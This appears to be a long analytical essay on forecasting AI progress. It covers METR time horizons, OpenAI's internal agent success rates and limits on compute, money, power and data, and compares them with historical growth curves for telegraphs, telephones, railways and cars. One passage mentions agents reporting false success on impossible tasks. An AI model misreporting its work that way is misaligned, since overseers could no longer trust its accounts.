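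Small changes on this scale may still have large effects. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began once the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on the same text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores mean typical probabilities of 47% and 44% for the correct next piece of text, a difference that would not suggest a breakthrough on a chart. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has shown that the lower perplexity caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving too.

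### How the required success rate changes the horizon

A time horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. From the success curve that METR fits, the horizon at a success rate *q* is

$$h_q = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *β* again sets how sharply success falls with task length. At a *β* of 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 11 minutes. The last figure relies heavily on the exact form of the curve, since very few test results bear on it.

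Which success rate matters depends on how long answers take to check and how much time mistakes waste. Suppose an agent succeeds a fraction *q* of the time, checking its answer takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the task, and a person redoes every failure. Using the agent then takes *c* + (1 − *q*) of the original time on average, so it saves time whenever *q* exceeds *c*. If checking takes a fifth of the time, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the work by 30%. But if nobody checks, and a mistake wastes 100 times as long as a person would take to do the task, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time to save any.

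As long as *β* stays constant, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double at the same pace. A stricter standard then lowers the curve and delays every forecast by a fixed amount, but does not change the curve's shape. METR's tests fit this pattern, but OpenAI's internal figures do not seem to.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI system to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI counts only tasks with a clear outcome. Unlike the tasks in METR's tests, these come from real work, so they include vague requests and complicated code.

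The success rate varies widely with the type of work. In the November figures from TechRadar and the iXBT article, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 72% of technical questions, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involved code that runs models for users. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these types of work, so a change in the mix of tasks could move it even if no agent improved.

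Under METR's equation, OpenAI's four overall success rates for March and October implied that the 50% horizon doubled in five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

These rates may overstate what agents can do alone. According to OpenAI's September account, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. TechRadar says the November rates are for work done without human intervention, but also reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

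The rates may also understate progress. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents got better. If they delegate harder tasks each month, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improve.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that data of this kind should replace benchmark extrapolations. Besides the gaps of 33 and 41 times given earlier, he reports that the 80% horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The Google data come from the model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon.

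His largest ratios are for the best model available on 1 September 2026. His ECI-based estimate of its 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The smaller gap of 33 times is the fairer test of benchmarks because it compares estimates for the same models.

One of three critics' objections that Naam lists is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, and METR's own results support it. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra would mean 7 to 10 hours at 80%. Naam's estimate is 26.7 hours, about three to four times as long. Using 7 to 10 hours reduces the gap between benchmark and workplace from 133 times to between 33 and 50 times. The gap is still very large, but much of the 133-fold figure seems to come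 from the conversion from ECI and not from METR's tests.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. At 4.4 ECI points per doubling, a 33-fold lead would be about 22 points, or a year and a half of progress. Their public models are much closer than that. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ECI. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but even a large lead would not explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse at OpenAI's work than their test scores suggest. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detailed figures than OpenAI.

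The remaining objection, that some tasks at work are impossible, could change the result most. A file may be missing, for example, or the idea may be wrong. If a share *m* of tasks is impossible, the observed success rate is (1 − *m*)*p*, where *p* is the success rate on the rest. With *m* above 20%, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%, so it would have no 80% horizon on real work.

The next table applies this correction to OpenAI's four success rates. The shares of impossible tasks are invented, and the horizons apply only to possible tasks.

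| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 1.5 to 5.7 hours | 25 to 78 minutes | 4.3 months |

The 80% horizon appears to stagnate if the fitted curve assumes that no tasks are impossible, but it doubles almost as fast as METR's horizons if the curve assumes that 30% are. As agents improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures at every task length. A curve that ignores this becomes flatter, which keeps the 80% horizon low. The slow growth that Naam emphasizes may therefore be real or may come from fitting the wrong curve, and we can't tell which from four percentages.

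Even a 30% share raises the October figure only about fivefold, to 78 minutes, still well below the 7 to 10 hours that METR's results imply for GPT-6 Astra. Impossible tasks also matter in practice, because an agent may spend hours on one or report a false success, whereas a good researcher notices that the request cannot work and explains why.

A human success rate on the same work would help distinguish between these explanations. People often failed METR's long tasks too. If OpenAI's researchers finish 95% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks, the agents' October rate of 35% mostly reflects the agents' own limits. If the researchers finish 60%, much of the shortfall comes from the tasks themselves.

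## How close computing power, data, money and electricity are to their limits

Forecasters who know what went into the models can sometimes predict a slowdown before it shows in the curve, because people can count chips, power plants and budgets years ahead. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes about five times as much computing power as the one before, and that chipmakers can supply enough for two more doublings. A forecaster who knew this would predict two doublings at the old pace and then a slowdown, unless something made up for the shortage of chips.

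Forecasts of inputs can also be wrong. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 spending on AI infrastructure rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In the law from Kaplan and colleagues, prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so each 10% cut in error requires about 8 times as much computing power as before. Halving the error requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Reducing error at a steady percentage rate therefore requires exponentially growing inputs.

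Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated an exponent for the time horizon itself. They used two families of downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in size but hardly at all in training method. The time horizon *h* rose roughly as

$$h \propto (A\,C)^{0.454}$$

where *C* is training computing power and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so that *AC* is effective compute. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 2^(1/0.454), or 4.6 times as much effective compute. The table assumes that a $1 billion training run produces a model with a 40-hour horizon, and that neither algorithms nor chip prices improve.

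| Time horizon | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | $1 billion |
| 80 hours | $4.6 billion |
| 160 hours | $21 billion |
| 320 hours | $98 billion |
| 640 hours | $450 billion |
| 1,280 hours | $2.1 trillion |

The exponent is uncertain. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, but there were only two families, and the horizons levelled off slightly among the largest models. If returns diminish as models grow, the later steps will require even more than the table shows.

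### Training computing power and chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

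Leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its illustration assumes that they start with 20% in May 2026 and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. They would then use about 80% of the world's total within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in three years, around spring 2029. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the total. This limit could come sooner if rivals such as Google keep their own chips.

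Chipmakers might speed up production. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But AI chips also need fast memory, and the Federal Reserve (2026) said in July that high-bandwidth memory was becoming a binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix together make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% so far in 2026, which suggests that demand already exceeded supply.

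### Capital spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent 11% of its revenue on buildings and equipment in 2022 and 23% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23% a year. If those trends continue, their combined spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its operating cash by mid-2026, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

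The crossing seems to have come slightly early, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that combined spending began to exceed operating cash flow in the second quarter. The companies are still very profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But to keep increasing their spending, they now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. If both trends continued for two years after the crossing, savings and outside money would have to cover almost half of the spending.

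Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of this debt, and Google supports the data-centre leases. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth. This evidence covers one fast-growing borrower with strong backers, and lenders could become much more cautious if revenue growth slowed.

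The size of the economy is a firmer limit. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. (Within the United States, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, double its earlier share.) If spending starts at 1% of world output and grows 70% a year while output grows 5% in money terms, the number of years *n* until it reaches a share *S* is

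$$n = \frac{\ln(S/1\%)}{\ln(1.70/1.05)}$$

| Share of world output | Years from 2026 at 70% growth | Years from 2026 at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 15 |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories. If AI spending kept growing 70% a year, it would equal all of that investment by early 2033. Its growth therefore has to slow before then, and probably by around 2030, when spending would pass 5% of world output, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. At 30% growth a year, AI spending could keep rising well into the 2030s.

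This limit tightens for the frontier companies once they use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that the world would then have to more than double its AI spending every year to keep these companies' computing power growing fourfold a year, even though computing power keeps getting cheaper.

### Electricity

According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because each year's chips do about 1.4 times as much computation per watt as the previous year's.

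The record for power at a single site was about 1.1 gigawatts in early 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If it kept growing at the same pace, it would reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028, the largest planned campus size considered in Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Companies can also spread one training run over several sites, although Epoch AI assumed they could combine only 10% to 40% of the available power and chips.

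The largest data center planned for January 2028 would have about 30% less computing power than the current trend predicts, a delay of three or four months. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's database listed no site due to surpass SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until October 2027. By January 2028, the largest listed site would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit, compared with about 5.2 million if computing power at the largest site kept doubling every seven months. The database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, so an unlisted site could close the gap.

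Epoch AI judges that scaling will probably continue through 2030, though frontier models will by then need gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. It made this forecast in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, written for a study that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025.

### Text and researchers

Human-written text may run short sooner. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the usable public stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

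A rough calculation gives a similar date. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The amount of text then grows with the square root of computing power, so if computing power grows fivefold a year, the text grows about 2.2-fold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that growth rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2028.

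This limits pre-training more than it limits progress overall, because reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers and not more human prose.

There is no such fixed stock of researchers. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold every five years, according to figures Whitfill and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company of 5,000 people would have 50,000 after five years, which is ordinary for a large technology company, and 500,000 after ten, more than Microsoft and Alphabet employ together. Well before then, it would struggle to find people as good as its first hires, though AI systems might do part of the work.

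### Slower computing growth and the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues also worked out what a slowdown in computing power would do to METR's trend. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that experiments need chips, and that ideas get harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power. If *g* is the growth rate of computing power for both training and experiments, and *k* is that multiple, the horizon grows at

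$$g_h = 0.454\,(1 + k)\,g$$

Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Including human researchers as a second input to algorithms reduces the loss only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that growth in computing power will slow from about 2028. Applying the model to these projections delays a 50% horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

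Those dates start from the old seven-month doubling time and are already too late. At METR's latest pace, models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027, before the slowdown begins. If horizon growth halved in January 2028, that would delay a horizon of one working year only from May to September 2028, but a horizon of 100 working years from May 2030 to September 2032.

Kwa and colleagues expect a milder effect, since companies short of chips may invest more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues in effect reply that work on algorithms needs the same chips. Recent data fit Whitfill and colleagues' model poorly, though. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the reason in Anthropic's case. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips.

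### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects a slowdown because developers are running out of cheap ways to use computing power. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

Reinforcement learning is Ord's main example. In February 2026, he thought developers could increase the computing power used for it about tenfold before it matched that of pre-training. Suppose pre-training costs 10 units and reinforcement learning 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 11 units to 20, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it to 110. Ord thought companies could also afford that second step, since GPT-4.5 had already used about ten times as much computing power as earlier models. He thought any further tenfold increase would be much harder to pay for.

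Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. A model may work for hours on a problem and learn only whether its answer was right. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* gives his estimate that models can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training this way than in pre-training. Letting models reason for longer also helps, but the user pays for it on every task. Ord suspects that the cost of running agents is rising even faster than the length of their tasks, though he calls his evidence for this weak. METR's chart wouldn't show such a rise, because it doesn't include cost.

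The rapid growth METR reported in November 2026 is consistent with his forecast, since he expected only a little slowing that year. He thinks scaling might matter about half as much as it did, but he doesn't predict a halt, and he allows that a new technique could change that outlook.

### Algorithmic efficiency

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* responds to Ord by pointing to algorithms and chips, whose improvement doesn't depend on rising budgets. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips improve 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stops rising.

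The figure for algorithms is far less certain than the one for chips. Whitfill and colleagues subtract the part due to computing power from the growth in METR's horizons and get 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. A tenfold saving in computing power could therefore take anywhere from less than eight months to about three and a half years. Epoch AI finds an even wider range for the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But cheaper chips and smaller profit margins can also lower prices.

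A more direct approach is to hold computing power fixed and see whether newer models do better. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with about 7,000 model versions, most of them downloadable, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training computing power, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then tested whether a boundary fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next.

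The old boundary held on four of the benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. On these, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In competition mathematics, however, newer models repeatedly scored above the old boundary. The shift was smaller for instruction following. When Zhang and colleagues added models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still held except in mathematics.

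This may mean that better methods have mostly raised mathematics scores, while other subjects still need more computing power. However, the boundary counts only the computing power used in pre-training, so developers could also have raised mathematics scores by using more computing power for reinforcement learning, not by improving efficiency. Most of the periods were also only three months long, which left little time for a boundary to move.

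Another of their estimates, over a longer span, suggests that the boundaries do move. For models with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam and one of the four "stable" benchmarks. Small models have therefore improved a good deal outside mathematics too, although larger ones keep a clear lead there.

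### A slower rise or a ceiling

If AI spending stopped growing, better chips would still raise the computing power a fixed budget buys by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The next table applies Whitfill and colleagues' formula to this case, starting from fivefold growth in computing power, 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. It shows the results if algorithmic progress keeps its pace and if it slows in proportion to growth in computing power.

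| Yearly growth in computing power | Horizon doubling time if algorithms keep their pace | Horizon doubling time if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent training runs) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5-fold (chip supply) | 4.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.4-fold (constant spending) | 6.5 months | 17 months |

Even in the slowest case, a 40-hour horizon would grow about sevenfold in four years, to about 280 hours. At the present pace, it would grow about 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic chart, the slowdown makes the line less steep, but the line keeps rising instead of flattening as an S-curve does.

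Epoch AI makes the same distinction when it says that slower computing growth around 2029 need not mean a "wall". Companies that stop increasing their spending still add chips every year, so the total keeps rising until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. Researchers can also keep training better models with the computing power they have. A shortage of inputs would produce a true ceiling only if chips also stopped improving and researchers ran out of better algorithms, and none of the limits on money, electricity or text implies that.

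## How the telegraph, the telephone and the railways grew

The telegraph and canals have already risen and declined, and railways in several countries are well past their peak, so their growth curves are complete, unlike those of language models. The adoption of these technologies often followed a different curve from their performance.

### Telegrams and telegraph wires

The United States had about 40 miles of telegraph line in 1846 and about 23,000 miles in 1852, nearly 600 times as much. The figures below, from the US Census Bureau's historical series, show how many telegrams people sent. They cover only Western Union, the dominant company, up to 1910 and the whole industry from 1920.

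| Year | Telegrams (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 9 |
| 1880 | 29 |
| 1890 | 56 |
| 1900 | 63 |
| 1910 | 75 |
| 1920 | 156 |
| 1930 | 212 |
| 1945 | 236 |
| 1960 | 124 |
| 1970 | 70 |

Western Union's traffic grew by about 12% a year in the 1870s, 7% in the 1880s and 1% in the 1890s. A logistic curve through the figures for 1880, 1890 and 1900 has a ceiling of 64 million telegrams a year. Western Union passed that level before 1910, and the industry kept growing, apart from a dip in the Depression, until the end of the Second World War.

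Messages across the Atlantic sped up in one large step, when the telegraph cable replaced the steamship. News took about ten days to cross by steamship. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria, and it failed within weeks. The cable of 1866 carried about eight words a minute, so it could have sent the same greeting in about 12 minutes. After that, a faster cable could save only minutes, and much of the remaining delay came from clerks and messengers.

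By 1924 a new type of undersea cable, wrapped in a magnetic alloy, could carry about 300 words a minute, nearly 40 times as many as the cable of 1866. On land, engineers found ways to send several messages over one wire at the same time. Joseph Stearns's duplex system of 1872 sent one message in each direction, and Thomas Edison's quadruplex of 1874 sent two each way. In France, Émile Baudot's multiplex system let several operators share a line by taking turns many times a minute. Western Union's multiplex, introduced in 1913, carried eight messages at once. The number of messages per wire doubled twice within two years and then took almost four decades to double again.

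The telephone came out of the same effort. Alexander Graham Bell was working on a telegraph that would send several messages as musical tones when he found a way to transmit speech, which he patented in 1876. But the telephone was slow to displace the telegram because long-distance calls were expensive. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 when the line opened in 1915 and about $2.50 just after the Second World War. Telegram traffic peaked in 1945, 69 years after Bell's patent, and Western Union sent its last telegram in 2006.

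### Household telephones

There were about 4 telephones per 1,000 Americans in 1890, 18 in 1900 and 82 in 1910. Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then entered the business. The Census Bureau's series for households begins in 1920, when 35% had a telephone. The share reached 41.6% in 1929, fell to about 31% in 1933 and did not return to its 1929 level until the early 1940s.

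The table compares the actual shares with two logistic forecasts that both assume a ceiling of 100% of households. One uses only the figures for 1920 and 1929, and the other only those for 1940 and 1950.

| Year | Households with a telephone | Forecast from 1929 | Forecast from 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35% | | |
| 1930 | 41% | 42% | |
| 1940 | 37% | 50% | |
| 1950 | 62% | 58% | |
| 1960 | 78% | 65% | 82% |
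| 1970 | 87% | 72% | 93% |
| 1980 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| 1990 | 95% | 83% | 99% |
| 2000 | 98% | 87% | nearly 100% |

A forecaster in 1929 would have expected slow, steady growth, with half of all households connected by telephone by 1940. The forecast would have been nearly right for 1950, but only because the Depression and the boom after it roughly cancelled out. For 1970, it would have been 15 percentage points too low.

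In 1935, with the share at 32%, the same forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the telephone had peaked. Four households in ten might have been all that wanted one at the going price, and radio ownership was still rising, so families had not stopped buying new technology. But people might instead have given up their telephones because they had lost their incomes. The household figures were consistent with both explanations, which implied very different futures.

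In the decade to 1950, the share of homes with a telephone rose by 25 percentage points. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would have predicted a telephone in every home by about 1965. The logistic forecast was much more accurate, never more than about six points off, mainly because the number of households gave it the right ceiling.

The capacity of telephone cables kept growing as adoption of the telephone levelled off. The first transatlantic telephone cable, in 1956, carried 36 calls at once, and the first transatlantic cable made of optical fibre, in 1988, could carry about 40,000. On average, capacity doubled roughly every three years, while the share of American households with a telephone flattened out above 90%.

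The forecaster of 1950 would have been right about landlines, but mobile phones later raised the ceiling for telephones as a whole. A household needs only one landline, but each person in it can have a mobile phone. By the end of 2016, just over half of American homes had a mobile phone and no landline, according to the US National Health Interview Survey. Hilbert, in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more, and how much by better technology?*, finds that telephone and other telecommunication subscriptions seem to level off at two to three per person. With 2.5 people to a household, one line per household is only 0.4 per person, so the new ceiling is at least five times as high.

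### Canals and railways

Nobody could know in advance the maximum length, or ceiling, that a canal or railway network would reach. In *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, Grübler (1990) estimated each ceiling afterwards by fitting an S-curve to the network's length. He measured how long growth lasted as the time a network took to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

| Network | Fitted ceiling (km) | Year of fastest growth | Years from 10% to 90% | What followed |
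|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, England | 5,880 | 1784 | 84 | Growth ended around 1850, then decline |
| Canals, France | 4,825 | 1832 | 41 | Little change from 1870 to the 1920s |
| Canals, United States | 7,010 | 1835 | 31 | Over 4,000 km closed by 1900 |
| Railways, United Kingdom | 33,900 | 1858 | 57 | Half closed between 1928 and 1986 |
| Railways, United States | 526,100 | 1891 | 55 | About 200,000 km closed between 1929 and 1986 |
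| Railways, world | 1,323,000 | 1893 | 57 | Roughly constant after 1930 |

England's canal age began with the Bridgewater Canal, which the Duke of Bridgewater opened in 1761 to carry coal from his mine to Manchester. Some canals paid dividends of 70% a year, and sometimes far more. During the "canal mania" of the 1790s, Parliament passed more than 80 canal acts within a few years. Canal building ran ahead of Grübler's curve around 1795 and then fell back to it.

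Grübler argues that a forecaster could have predicted as early as 1800, a generation before the first railways, that canal building would level off. By his curve, the English network had already reached about 70% of its ceiling. However, he fitted the curve to the whole history. A forecaster in 1800 would have had data that ended just after a canal mania, and might well have expected much more building. Railways affected the canals more after building ended, when they took the canals' traffic and most canals in the United States closed.

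The world's railway network stopped growing around 1930, when industrial countries were closing about as many lines as developing countries were building. Austria's network, however, stayed at around 6,000 km from 1919 onwards rather than declining after its peak. Traffic could grow even as a network shrank. American railways carried about 450 billion ton-miles of freight in 1929 and about 920 billion in 1980, on far fewer miles of line.

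### How much the railway ceiling depended on the curve

Grübler also tested how well different S-curves recovered the size of the American network, which peaked at 300,000 miles in 1929. The fits in the table below used data up to 1920, when the network had completed about 90% of its rise according to his main curve. The Gompertz curve is an S-curve that grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling rather than at half, so it takes longer to level off. The Sharif–Kabir family lets the user adjust how lopsided the curve is.

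| Curve | Ceiling using data from 1830 (miles) | Ceiling using data from 1855 (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, fitted in three ways | 309,000 to 333,000 | 333,000 to 342,000 |
| Sharif–Kabir, various settings | 327,000 to 406,000 | 368,000 to 493,000 |
| Gompertz | 496,000 | 549,000 |

Over the whole period from 1830, the Gompertz curve and the best logistic curve each explained more than 99% of the variation in the data, but the Gompertz ceiling was about 65% above the true peak and the logistic ceiling about 10% above it. Every fit put the ceiling too high, which is the opposite of the bias Modis warns about.

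For British railways, the Gompertz curve came within about 4% of the peak, and Grübler preferred it to the logistic for describing the whole history. A forecaster who chose a curve based on Britain would therefore have been badly wrong about the United States. Part of the difference arose because British statistics left out private horse-drawn railways at coal mines, making the network's early growth look more abrupt than it was.

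Growth can resume even after an S-curve is complete, as it did in Russia. The Tsarist empire's railways followed a curve with a ceiling of about 73,900 km and had reached 70,200 km by 1913. The Soviet Union then roughly doubled the network, to 145,600 km in 1986. Its canals grew from about 900 km to more than 20,000 km. Grübler describes each case with two successive logistic curves, and concedes that this may look arbitrary. Nothing in the early data pointed to the second rise, which depended on a revolution and a government committed to building.

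### Roads and cars

Roads existed long before cars, so the total length of a country's roads is a poor measure of the growth of motor transport. The American road network grew only from 3.16 million miles in 1921 to 3.86 million in 1985. The main change was that more of the roads were surfaced. Grübler fits a logistic curve to the length of surfaced roads. The curve has a ceiling of 6.04 million km, rises fastest in 1951 and takes 64 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

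Unlike the canals and railways, surfaced roads were still spreading when he wrote, so his ceilings for them were forecasts. The American network had reached 93% of its estimated ceiling by 1985, and he gave a 90% chance that its final length would be between 5.6 and 6.3 million km. The Soviet network had completed only a little over half of its estimated growth. His best estimate of its final length was 1.43 million km, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.3 million km.

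The number of cars in the world shows a different kind of slowdown. It grew by around 30% a year until 1930, when there were about 30 million, and then by about 5% a year until 1985. Grübler's explanation is that cars first replaced horse-drawn vehicles, for which they were an excellent substitute, and then had to compete with railways for longer journeys. The number of cars still rose another 13-fold after 1930, to almost 400 million, so an observer in the 1930s would have been wrong to conclude from the slowdown that it was nearing a ceiling.

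### The Fisher–Pry model

Surfaced roads spread mainly by replacing unsurfaced ones, and cars by replacing horses. In 1971, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed a simple model for such replacements. Let *F* be the new technology's share of the market, so that the old one has 1 − *F*. Then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = b\,F\,(1-F), \qquad \frac{F}{1-F} = e^{a+bt}$$

where *b* sets the speed of the replacement and *a* its date. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The ratio *F*/(1 − *F*) compares the new technology's share with the old one's, and it grows exponentially, which makes the model easy to check and extend on a logarithmic chart.

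According to Grübler, the model assumes that the two technologies compete for the same market, that the new one gains share in proportion to the share it has yet to take, and that once it has a few percent of the market, it goes on to take all of it. Fisher and Pry found that 17 replacements, including those of natural fibres by synthetic ones and of older steelmaking methods by the basic oxygen process, followed the curve closely.

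Grübler finds that steam and motor ships took 55 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the tonnage of the world's merchant ships, and dates the halfway point to 1894. That puts the 10% mark in about 1867 and the 90% mark in about 1922. The ratio of steam and motor tonnage to sail tonnage rose 81-fold in that time, from 1:9 to 9:1, so it doubled every 8.7 years.

Market share can mislead as a measure of how much of a technology there is, because an old technology can lose share while it is still expanding and improving. The tonnage of sailing ships kept rising for some time after steamships appeared, and shipbuilders made sailing ships faster. Railways' share of the total length of American canals, railways and surfaced roads peaked around 1870, almost 60 years before the railway network stopped growing. The telegraph also kept expanding and improving for decades while it lost share to the telephone.

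The model's weakest assumption is that a new technology with a few percent of the market will take all of it. In 1900, American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Electric cars had 38% of the market and then almost disappeared for most of a century. The formula also covers only two competitors. When a third arrives, as roads did while railways were still replacing canals, the leading technology's share peaks below 100% and then falls. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojša Nakićenović extended the model to cover several competitors, but their version cannot include a technology before it has begun to gain a share.

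### A century of storing, sending and processing information

In these histories, the adoption of individual devices and networks levelled off, sometimes at a limit people could have counted beforehand, such as the number of households. The service they provided often kept improving because another technology took over. Measuring that improvement means following a function, such as sending information, across all the devices that have performed it.

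Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT did this for information technology in 2006. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) repeated the results alongside new ones for energy.

| Function | Measure | Period | Improvement per year | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 21% | 3.5 years |
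| Storage | Information per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26% | 3 years |
| Transmission | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 19% | 4 years |
| Transmission | Bandwidth per length of cable and dollar | 1850–2004 | 19% | 4 years |
| Processing | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 37% | 2 years |
| Processing | Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 31% | 2.5 years |

The bandwidth series covers undersea cables and, later, the main lines of the internet, so it runs from the telegraph through the telephone to optical fibre. The capacity of the best line grew 19% a year for 154 years, which multiplied it several hundred billion times, although the telegraph was almost gone by the end.

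Koh and Magee conclude that S-curves describe how technologies spread and that people have wrongly applied them to how well technologies perform. They argue that performance improves exponentially because knowledge accumulates. Each advance builds on all earlier ones, so each improvement is proportional to the level already reached. Exponential improvement also requires companies to keep paying for the work, which they will do if better performance brings in more revenue.

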